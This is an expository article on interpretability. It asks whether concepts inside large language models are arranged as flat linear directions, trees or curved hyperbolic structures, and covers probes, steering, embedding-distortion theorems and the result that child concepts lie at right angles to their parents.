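# Is concept geometry inside large language models hierarchical and curved, or flat?

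## What flat, hierarchical and curved mean for a model's representations

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. Internally it works on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each vector marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained models work, can therefore ask how far the point for "dog" lies from the point for "wolf", or whether the days of the week sit along a line or around a ring. They ask such questions partly because safety researchers would like to detect deception or refusal from a model's vectors, and to change the model's behaviour by changing the vectors. The tools for both jobs rely on an assumption about how concepts are arranged in the space.

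The common assumption is that a model's representation space is flat and that a concept is a straight direction in it. This may not be the whole picture. Concepts form hierarchies, which are roughly trees, and trees fit more naturally into hyperbolic space (a space of constant negative curvature) than into a flat space of few dimensions. Other concepts, such as the days of the week, form a cycle. Discussions of this topic often conflate the claim that a model's representations are hierarchical with the claim that they are curved. The words "linear" and "curved" also each cover several claims.

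### Activations, unembedding vectors and softmax

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation (or hidden state in some papers). This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early, much-studied OpenAI model, and thousands in larger models. The activation for "bank" differs from one sentence to the next because the layers mix in information from the tokens before it.

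At the end of the stack the model has to turn the last activation into a prediction. It stores one further vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector, and scores each candidate token by a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. With h for the last activation and u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y,

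P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(z)),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "the", and an activation of (2, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%.

This formula describes only the last layer. An activation from a middle layer still passes through the remaining layers, which are not linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theorems built on the softmax formula therefore do not carry over to middle layers, although much of the experimental work is on those layers.

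### Probing and steering

A probe is a small model that reads a property off activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels (sentences marked true or false, for instance), runs them through the language model, records the activations at a chosen layer and fits a formula that predicts the label. The usual formula is logistic regression,

P(property holds) = σ(w · h + b),

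where w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since everything hangs on a single weighted sum, such a linear probe draws one flat boundary through activation space, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model uses it, and Lee and colleagues treat these as claims that need separate evidence. An unsuccessful probe is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong property. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a small model trained on records of Othello games, which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move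 or to the opponent reached 99%.

Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. In the standard form, a researcher picks a vector v and a strength t, then replaces the activation h with h + tv before the remaining layers run. The vector may be the weights of a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. Steering can help show whether a model uses a representation, because an output that changes as intended is evidence that the later layers respond to what the researcher altered. But steering can also have side effects. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "He is my". Steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

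Probe weights and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows the difference through a change of coordinates. If someone doubles the first entry of every activation and adjusts the rest of the model so that its outputs stay the same, a steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). Probe weights of (1, 1) have to become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two lists were identical before the change and now point in different directions. Converting probe weights into a steering vector therefore requires a rule for measuring lengths and angles. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering, describes the ordinary practice of adding the weights unchanged as "the flat choice" of that rule.

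### Four meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. The phrase caught on after Nelson Elhage and colleagues used it in a 2022 paper on small artificial networks. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers with the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but almost nothing could refute the weak one. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, which seems right, because researchers often mean quite different things by the hypothesis. Yao and colleagues distinguish four such meanings.

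In the oldest view, a concept is a constant displacement. In early word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector could represent the change of gender. Such steps are much more regular on some tests than on others. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

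A concept may also count as linear because a linear probe can read it. This requires only a flat boundary between the activations that have the property and those that lack it, so it doesn't imply constant steps.

On a third reading, linearity describes how an activation is put together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts it as a layer representing a set of features by a weighted sum of vectors, one vector to each feature:

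h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where each W is a feature's direction, each x says how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. Proponents usually add that the features far outnumber the dimensions and that only a few are active at once. So many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can come close. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, takes this picture for granted.

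A concept may also occupy a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Olah cares more about linearity, which means that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up. A feature with several dimensions can be linear in this sense. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a test for whether such a feature is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call it irreducible if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude would fail the test if the two were independent. A feature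 with a separate dimension for each dog breed would fail because only one dimension is active at a time.

The same set of points can satisfy some of these readings and fail others. If the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals around a circle, no constant displacement takes each day to the next. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday, for example, point 154 degrees apart. A linear probe can still pick out any single day, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the other six. The circle also satisfies the subspace reading, because it lies in a plane, and vectors in that plane can be added to those for other features. But no single direction preserves the order of the week, because projecting the circle onto a line mixes days from its two halves. Engels and colleagues, who report circles of this kind in real models, accept that they are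 linear in the subspace sense and deny only that one dimension is enough.

As Yao and colleagues observe, none of the four readings requires a way to measure length or angle, though the evidence for them often does. Stretching the axes keeps straight lines straight and preserves sums. That the space is flat is a stronger claim because it concerns distances.

### Hierarchy as set inclusion

One concept is above another in a hierarchy when the first includes the second. Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so the set of dogs lies inside the set of mammals, which lies inside the set of animals. Inclusion is transitive, so every dog is also an animal. Linguists call the broader term a hypernym and the narrower one a hyponym. Other relations, such as part to whole, also connect words in layers, but they are not hierarchies in this sense because a wheel is not a kind of car.

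Most tests of hierarchy in language models need a reference for comparison, usually WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses from Princeton University. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes its basic unit as the synset, a set of synonyms that share a sense, so "leaf" as part of a plant and "leaf" as a sheet of paper belong to different synsets. Each noun synset points to its hypernym, a more general synset. The chain from "dog" passes through "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal", among others, to "animal" and eventually "entity". Miller adds that a synset usually has only one hypernym, so the nouns nearly form a tree. They don't form an exact tree because a concept can belong to two categories that do not contain each other, as a mother is both a woman and a parent. Princeton no longer develops the original database, but a successor, Open English Wordnet, holds 120,564 synsets.

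*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses WordNet's hypernym links as its working definition of semantic hierarchy. This is convenient and reasonable for animals and plants, but less reliable for abstract words, where it can be unclear which set a word names or whether, for example, calmness is a kind of feeling. A poor match between activations and WordNet may therefore be partly due to WordNet's classifications.

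Unembedding vectors also don't cover every concept, because each vector belongs to a single token and many concepts take several. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, who falls under "baseball player" but whose name has no unembedding vector of its own. Researchers studying such names have to use activations instead.

### Three meanings of "curved"

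The most ambitious claim is that the distances between a model's representations fit a hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with radius, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that used this property to build hyperbolic word embeddings, which represent tree-like hierarchies in fewer dimensions than flat space needs. Whether the claim holds can depend on how one measures the distance between each pair of representations.

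A different claim is that the activations lie on a bent curve or surface inside ordinary flat space. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold when some quantity, such as the time of year, varies smoothly along it. The circle of weekdays is the simplest case. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.90 apart along the arc and 0.87 apart in a straight line. Days three steps apart are 2.69 apart along the arc but only 1.95 apart in a straight line, because the straight line crosses the empty middle of the circle.

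The circle also shows why bending alone is weak evidence for hyperbolic space. Extrinsic curvature is how a shape bends within the space around it, while intrinsic curvature can be detected by measuring distances along the shape itself. A circle has only extrinsic curvature, because you can cut a loop of string and lay it straight without stretching it. The same is true of a sheet of paper rolled into a tube. A sphere has intrinsic curvature, so no piece of it will lie flat without stretching or tearing. The angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees on a sphere and less than 180 in hyperbolic space. Hyperbolic curvature is intrinsic, so a ring of weekdays, however clean, is not evidence for it.

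The remaining sense of "curved" keeps the points where they are but measures the distances between them differently. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) motivates this by noting that two activations can be close in ordinary distance yet lead to very different predictions, or far apart yet lead to similar ones. Suppose a model has only two tokens to choose between, and x is the difference between their scores. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the favoured token from 50% to 73%, while moving it the same distance from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%. If distance should reflect what the model does, the first step should count as much longer than the second.

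Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, write the length of a path π through activation space as

L(π) = ∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt.

Here π′(t) is the velocity along the path, and G is a matrix that sets how much a small step in each direction from each point adds to the path's length. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, length has its ordinary meaning and geodesics are straight lines. Wurgaft and colleagues consider two alternatives. One makes steps count as longer where activations rarely occur, so that geodesics stay in the curved region the activations fill. The other derives G from the model's outputs, so that a path's length is the total change in the model's predictions along it.

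The usual output-based metric is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the activation moves. For a softmax output, it equals the covariance of the unembedding vectors, each weighted by its token's current probability. When the model is almost certain of the next token, this covariance is tiny, so a long move in activation space counts as a short distance.

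A ruler can vary from place to place without the space being intrinsically curved. The two-token example has only one dimension, so spacing the marks on its axis differently makes the ruler uniform. Intrinsic curvature also need not be hyperbolic. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so under the Fisher ruler all possible predictions form part of a sphere, which has positive curvature. The predictions a given model can reach form a smaller surface within that sphere, which may curve differently. The word "flat" can also mislead. Park and colleagues argue against treating activation space as Euclidean, but they call the softmax geometry "dually flat". They mean that it has two natural coordinate systems, each with its own straight lines, and that a line straight in one is generally bent in the other.

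### Why neither property implies the other

A representation can be hierarchical without being curved. For example, "animal" could have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0, 0), "bird" (1, 0, 1, 0) and "dog" (1, 1, 0, 1). Each concept keeps its parent's vector and adds one new component at right angles to it. The squared distance between any two concepts then equals the number of steps between them in the tree. From "dog" to "bird" it is three, by way of "mammal" and "animal". The space is flat, with ordinary Euclidean distance, but every new concept needs another dimension.

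A representation can also be curved without being hierarchical. The weekdays lie on a bent curve, and no day includes another. The Fisher metric varies in the two-token model, which has no hierarchy to represent. Distances can also fit a hyperbolic space well without reflecting inclusion. A model might group "dog" with "leash", "kennel" and "vet", and place that group within a broader one about homes and families. This would produce a convincing tree of topics, but not of kinds, since a leash is not a kind of dog.

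## What a tree needs from the space that holds it

Researchers expect hierarchies to be hyperbolic because the number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, which is faster than the space available on a flat surface grows with distance. In a binary tree, each level has twice as many nodes as the level above, so there are 1,024 nodes at level ten and about a million at level twenty. If you draw the tree on flat paper with its root in the middle and each level on a ring one step further out, the ring at radius r has circumference 2πr. The twentieth ring is only twice as long as the tenth but has to hold about a thousand times as many nodes, so nodes from unrelated branches end up side by side.

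### Exponential room

In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. For small circles this is close to the flat-plane value, 2πr. At radius 1 the circumference is 7.4, compared with 6.3 in the flat plane. At radius 5 it is 466 compared with 31, and at radius 10 it is 69,198 compared with 63. At larger radii, each extra unit of radius multiplies the circumference by about 2.7, which is more than the doubling per level that a binary tree needs. A tree with more children per node only needs longer edges.

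The method that most later work builds on comes from Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*. They use the Poincaré ball, a map that fits the whole of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The map shows angles correctly but shrinks lengths, and it shrinks them more and more towards the edge, which is infinitely far from the centre. The distance between two points u and v is

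d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ),

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary length of u and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Near the edge the two factors in the denominator approach zero, so small gaps on the map stand for large distances.

This formula makes shortest paths behave like paths in a tree. Suppose two points lie at right angles from the centre of the map, each halfway to the edge. The route between them through the centre has length 2.20, and the direct route has length 1.68. If both points move to 0.99 of the way to the edge, the lengths become 10.59 and 9.89, and at 0.999 they are 15.20 and 14.51. The difference levels off at about 0.69 as the points move outward, so it approaches zero as a share of the total length. In a tree the difference is exactly zero, because the only path between two siblings runs through their parent. In flat space, the direct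 route between two such points is 29% shorter at every distance from the centre.

*Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane* (Sarkar, 2011) had already turned this property into a construction. The construction puts the root at the centre and spaces its children evenly around a circle. It then moves one child to the centre by a reflection that preserves hyperbolic distances, spreads that child's own children over the free directions, and reflects everything back. Neighbouring nodes end up exactly the right distance apart. Other pairs end up slightly too close, but lengthening every edge by a large enough common factor makes the relative error as small as one likes. The usual measure of error is distortion, the worst factor by which an embedding stretches some distances relative to others. Enlarging all distances equally does not change it, and a perfect embedding has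 distortion 1. Sarkar proved that any finite tree fits in the hyperbolic plane with distortion below 1 + ε, for any ε above zero.

The flat plane cannot hold every tree with low distortion. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2002), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, proved that every tree with n nodes fits in the plane with distortion of order √n, and a packing argument shows that some trees need that much. Let a root have n children, each at distance 1, and choose the scale so that no distance shrinks. The children must then stay at least 2 apart. If they all lie within distance D of the root, n non-overlapping discs of radius 1 must fit inside a disc of radius D + 1, which requires n ≤ (D + 1)². A root with 10,000 children therefore forces a distortion of at least 99. In k dimensions the condition becomes n ≤ (D + 1)ᵏ, and by 20 dimensions it no longer restricts the distortion of this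 tree.

### The cost in precision

Hyperbolic space needs fewer dimensions than flat space to hold a tree, but more digits per coordinate. A point at hyperbolic distance 50 from the centre of the Poincaré ball lies about 4 × 10⁻²² from the ball's edge. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds that gap to zero, which puts the point on the edge, infinitely far from the centre.

De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, worked out how much precision a tree requires. Hyperbolic coordinates take roughly d bits to express a distance of d, where flat ones take about log d, and this holds for every way of writing hyperbolic coordinates. The edge length that Sarkar's construction needs is

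τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 log(2g/π),

where g is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. For a binary tree (g = 3) and a distortion of 1.1, this comes to about 14 per edge, so a leaf twenty levels down lies some 285 from the root. WordNet needed almost 500 bits per coordinate in two dimensions. De Sa and colleagues could cut that to 32 bits, but only by using ten dimensions. They also proved that no cleverer construction avoids the cost in general. The number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of the number of children, so hyperbolic space suits short, bushy hierarchies much better than long chains.

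### What the WordNet comparison showed

Nickel and Kiela learned their embeddings from data rather than constructing them by rule. The data were 743,241 pairs in which one WordNet noun is a direct or indirect hypernym of another. Training starts all 82,115 nouns near the centre of the ball, then moves them so that each noun lies closer to its hypernyms than to a sample of unrelated nouns. Distance is symmetric, so it does not indicate which noun of a pair is more general, but a noun's position can, because a point near the centre is fairly close to everything. A score combining distance and position had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings of the degree to which one thing is a type of another, compared with 0.39 for flat embeddings.

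Their best-known result compares how well each space reproduces the hierarchy. For each noun, they ranked the true hypernyms among all unrelated nouns by distance and scored the ranking by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. Hyperbolic embeddings with five dimensions scored 0.823, compared with 0.168 for flat embeddings with two hundred.

The flat figure turned out to be wrong, or at least unfair. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with the released code:

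| Dimensions | Flat, 2017 | Flat, rerun | Poincaré, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.856 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 0.112 | 0.891 |
| 50 | 0.140 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| 200 | 0.168 | 0.922 | 0.893 |

Nickel and Kiela attributed the discrepancy to regularisation in their original flat runs. Bansal and Benton suspect that this regularisation kept the flat vectors within a ball of radius 1, as the Poincaré method must keep its own vectors. When they imposed that limit on 100-dimensional flat embeddings, the score fell from 0.917 to about 0.12. Raising the limit to 5 restored the score fully. Flat space can evidently hold this hierarchy if it has enough dimensions and a large enough radius.

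Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, still cite the original comparison without the correction. They also say the hyperbolic model has two dimensions, although the smallest in the original table has five. Hyperbolic embeddings do have an advantage at very low dimension. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) found that in a WordNet search task at 16 dimensions, flat embeddings with standard training reached 43.0% recall and hyperbolic embeddings did better. But the hyperbolic embeddings still struggled to do well on near and distant pairs at once.

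### How badly flat space does

A flat space, whatever its number of dimensions, can reproduce a tree's distances exactly only if the tree is a chain without branches. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* with a root and three children. Each child is 1 from the root, and any two children are 2 apart. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the root must be the midpoint of the straight line between the first and second children. It must also be the midpoint between the first and third. The second and third children must then occupy the same point, though they should be 2 apart.

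The distortion grows with the depth of the tree, but extremely slowly. *Trees and Markov convexity* (Lee, Naor and Peres, 2007) reports Jean Bourgain's proof that a complete binary tree of depth h needs a distortion of order √(log h) in flat space, whatever the number of dimensions. It also reports Jiří Matoušek's result that no tree with n nodes, of any shape, needs a distortion of more than order √(log log n).

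Kloeckner (2013), in *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate*, shows where the error comes from. In a tree, two two-step paths can run from a node through the same child to two different grandchildren. If an embedding stretched both paths to their full length, both would be nearly straight, and the grandchildren would land almost on top of each other. So at least one path must fall a little short. Choosing the shorter paths and keeping every other generation gives a tree of half the depth with slightly smaller distortion. The same argument applies to the new tree, so it can be repeated about log₂ h times for a tree of depth h. Distortion cannot drop below 1, so the original distortion must have been large enough to stay at or above 1 after all those reductions.

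The leading term of Kloeckner's lower bound on the distortion is √(log₂ h)/(2√2), which reaches 2 only when the tree is about 4.3 billion levels deep. The true distortion may be some fixed multiple of this, so a realistic tree may still need a distortion above 2. But the distortion is known to grow only as fast as √(log h). Going from 20 levels to 40 takes a binary tree from two million nodes to two trillion and raises √(log h) by 11%. Bourgain's theorem does distinguish flat space from hyperbolic space, but growth this slow is little reason to expect a language model to use hyperbolic space.

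### An exact embedding with squared distances

Distortion is a demanding test because it requires distances in the embedding to be proportional to distances in the tree. If only the squared distances have to be proportional to tree distances, the method that gave "dog" and "bird" their vectors earlier represents any tree exactly. Coenen and colleagues were trying to explain a finding by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After a suitable linear transformation, squared distances between BERT's activations for the words in a sentence roughly matched the number of steps between those words in the sentence's grammatical tree.

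Put the root at zero. Give every edge of the tree its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all the other edges. Then let each node's vector be the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root. When you subtract one node's vector from another's, the part of the path that they share cancels. One unit vector remains, with a plus or minus sign, for each of the m edges on the path between the two nodes. These are all at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

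‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m.

Here is the embedding for a small tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| organism | 0 |
| plant | e₁ |
| animal | e₂ |
| flower | e₁ + e₃ |
| tree | e₁ + e₄ |
| bird | e₂ + e₅ |
| fish | e₂ + e₆ |

The difference between "bird" and "fish" is e₅ − e₆. Its squared length is 2, which matches the two edges between them through "animal". The difference between "bird" and "flower" is e₂ + e₅ − e₁ − e₃. Its squared length is 4, which matches the four edges through "animal", "organism" and "plant". Each child equals its parent plus a component at right angles to the parent, a pattern researchers call hierarchical orthogonality.

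Squaring is the smallest power that works for every tree. If a root has k children, the k unit vectors from the root to its children must include a pair at most √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart, and this limit falls towards √2 as k grows. A power p smaller than 2 would need every pair to be 2^(1/p) apart, which is more than √2, so it fails when k is large enough. With p = 1.5, for example, a root with five children cannot be embedded.

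Without the squaring, nodes that are m steps apart in the tree are √m apart in the embedding. In a binary tree of depth 20, the most distant leaves are 40 steps apart, and the distortion is √40, or about 6.3. A researcher who compared plain distances with the tree could conclude that this space represents the hierarchy badly, even though the squared distances match the tree exactly. The choice between plain and squared distances also affects any measure of how tree-like a set of points is, including the four-point test.

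The exact version needs n − 1 dimensions for n nodes, or 82,114 for a tree the size of WordNet's nouns. An approximate version needs far fewer. Coenen and colleagues replace the perpendicular edge vectors with random ones, which are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. With d dimensions and random vectors of average squared length 1, the squared distance between nodes m steps apart has mean m and standard deviation m√(2/d). (The paper prints a different expression for the standard deviation, but this one follows from its definition.) At 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, the typical error is 2.2%. Even the worst of the 3.4 billion pairs among 82,115 nodes should be off by only about 15%. A few thousand flat dimensions can therefore hold a very large tree, but whether trained models use them this way is an empirical question.

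### Where dimension still binds

Low dimension becomes a serious constraint when the tree is deep and the vectors' length is limited. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (Rawal and Vishwanath, 2026) considers a tree with m children per node and R levels, whose leaves must all fit inside a ball of fixed radius in k flat dimensions. There are so many leaves that two from widely separated branches must lie close together, at a distance of order exp(−R log m / 2k) times the radius. Any function that distinguishes those two must change steeply between them. Common training methods penalise steep functions, so a learner would need exponentially many examples. In hyperbolic space, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to mR log m.

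The dimension k appears in the exponent, however, so crowding matters much less in the high-dimensional spaces of language models. For a binary tree of 20 levels, the exponential factor is 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.998 in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, the tree would have to be thousands of levels deep before crowding mattered.

Rawal and Vishwanath also prove a limit on how many of a tree's contrasts, the independent comparisons between the branches under each node, a linear readout can capture. From k numbers it can capture only on the order of k contrasts, whether the geometry that produced those numbers is curved or flat. A binary tree of 20 levels has just over a million contrasts, so a readout from 4,096 dimensions would miss more than 99% of them. This limit applies to readouts that must reproduce the contrasts' actual values. A probe that only has to fall on the right side of a threshold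 can do much more. If the leaves are arranged around a circle in the order of the tree, a straight line can separate any branch from all the others in just two dimensions. However, the gaps around the line would be so small that a little noise would ruin the probe. In practice, a tree also has to share its dimensions with everything else that an activation encodes, so it has less room than these calculations assume.

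### Which changes of coordinates count as redescription

All these results assume a particular way of measuring distance, but for a language model it is much less obvious which way is right. If we change the coordinates of the same seven concepts so that e₅ becomes e₅ − e₂ and the other five axes stay the same, "bird" moves from e₂ + e₅ to e₅. Its squared distance is then 3 from both "fish" and "flower", so "bird" is no longer closer to "fish". This change is reversible and, like the earlier doubling of one entry, it can leave every probe reading and every output the same.

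Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of this kind merely redescribe the same representation. (Mathematicians call such a collection of changes a group, and the way it transforms vectors a group action.) The claim must also name the object in question, such as a displacement or a subspace, the procedure that extracts it, and the property that the researcher asserts. If an allowed change of coordinates can reverse the verdict, the claim is not about the representation but about one way of writing it down. They distinguish three families of changes, each contained in the one before:

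| Allowed changes | What survives | Examples of meaningful measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Any reversible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines, subspaces and their dimensions | Rank, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | Angles and ratios of distances as well | Cosine similarity, principal components |
| Rotation, reflection and a shift | Lengths and distances as well | Norms, the strength of a steering vector |

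The strongest findings are those that survive the first family, as linear structure does. Right angles between parent and child concepts do not survive it, as the bird example shows, and neither does the agreement between distances and a tree. Measures of tree-likeness that divide by the largest distance, such as relative hyperbolicity, survive a uniform change of scale but not a general linear map.

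A linear map can change how treelike a set of points looks, but it can't make flat space curved. For activation space itself to have intrinsic curvature, the measure of length must vary from place to place, as the Fisher metric does. So anyone who claims such curvature has to justify the metric as well as the measurements made with it.

In some parts of a model, the architecture makes ordinary angles between vectors an unreliable measure of geometry. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, compares query vectors with key vectors by dot products. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the transpose of Λ's inverse preserves these dot products, so the model computes the same function, but it can change the angles between keys. Rotary position encoding, a common way to mark the order of tokens, restricts the choice of Λ but still allows those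 angles to change. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys point in similar directions. It can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. This transformation doesn't change the activations that pass between layers, so it doesn't rule out claims about their angles or curvature.

One reply is that training produces one particular set of parameters, and their geometry is a fact about the model that people actually run. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they answer that anyone who wants to generalise from it must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. The reply seems to me adequate for monitoring a single deployed model, but a general claim that language models represent concepts in hyperbolic space needs evidence of that stability.

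A metric can earn its place by measuring something that the model does. For keys, Yao and colleagues propose the squared distance

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that the model actually produces. This equals the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Multiplying the queries by Λ changes Ω in a way that exactly offsets the change in the keys, so every equivalent version of the model gives the same distance.

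## The theorem that places child concepts at right angles to their parents

One way to choose how to measure distances and angles between concepts is to start from what steering should do. Adding a vector for "animal" to the last activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proved that in suitable coordinates this requires the vector for "mammal" to equal the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to the "animal" vector. They then looked for this pattern in two open models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Critics replied that nonsense categories produce much the same pictures, so the value of the evidence depends heavily on the controls.

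### One set of coordinates for activations and tokens

A concept has one version among the activations and another among the unembedding vectors. In slides for a talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the change from male to female. Among unembedding vectors it is roughly "queen" minus "king". Among activations it is roughly the activation after "She is the" minus the activation after "He is the". Park and colleagues want coordinates in which the two versions coincide. They pick a reversible matrix A and an origin u₀ and set

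g(y) = A(u(y) − u₀), h′ = A⁻ᵀh,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new score h′ · g(y) equals the old score h · u(y) minus h · u₀. That last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the model's predictions do not change.

Any reversible A has this property, so the predictions don't determine which A to use. Park and colleagues add a condition about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as sex and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They call an inner product causal if it puts the directions of such concepts at right angles.

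To estimate one, they follow their earlier paper and whiten the unembedding vectors. They set u₀ to the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary and A to Cov(u)^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. This gives the transformed unembedding vectors a variance of 1 in every direction. If the original vectors spread ten times as widely along one axis as along the others, whitening shrinks that axis by a factor of ten and stretches the activations along it by the same factor.

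### What a vector for "animal" has to do

Park and colleagues define hierarchy as inclusion between sets of tokens, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. A vector represents "animal" if adding any positive multiple of it to the activation raises the probability of an animal word without affecting concepts that are causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. Without the condition on subordinate concepts, the vector could be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

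Their theorem on magnitudes (Theorem 4) works out what this means for individual tokens. Adding c to the activation changes the log odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

c · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

"Dog" and "cat" are both animals, so the choice between them is subordinate to "animal" and its odds must stay put. The dot product of c with g("dog") must therefore equal its dot product with g("cat"), and the same goes for any two animals. It also goes for any two non-animals, such as "car" and "flower". But the odds of "dog" against "car" must rise, so animals all share one value and non-animals share a lower one. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the lower value is zero. They then give c a length equal to the animals' score along its direction, which yields

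c(animal) · g(y) = ‖c(animal)‖² if y is an animal, and 0 otherwise.

"Cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. No trained network will satisfy this condition perfectly, and Park and colleagues expect only that the scores cluster tightly around the two values. Because concepts now have lengths as well as directions, they can be added and subtracted, so the contrast between mammal and bird is c(bird) − c(mammal).

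### Why the right angle follows

The main result (Theorem 8) states that

c(animal) · (c(mammal) − c(animal)) = 0.

The difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. The child's own vector is not, because it includes the parent's vector in full.

The proof starts with the score that the step c(mammal) − c(animal) gives each token: one value for all mammals, another for all other animals, and zero for everything else. Adding the step to an activation therefore changes the odds of a mammal against another kind of animal, but not the odds between two mammals or between two other animals. This means the step represents the contrast "mammal rather than some other animal". That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding c(animal) must not affect it. Under a causal inner product, a vector that does not affect a concept is perpendicular to that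 concept's vector, so c(animal) is perpendicular to the step.

The theorem has three corollaries. The contrast between "mammal" and "bird" is perpendicular to "animal". It is also perpendicular to the contrast between "animal" and "plant". Successive steps down the hierarchy, such as from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "dog", are perpendicular to each other.

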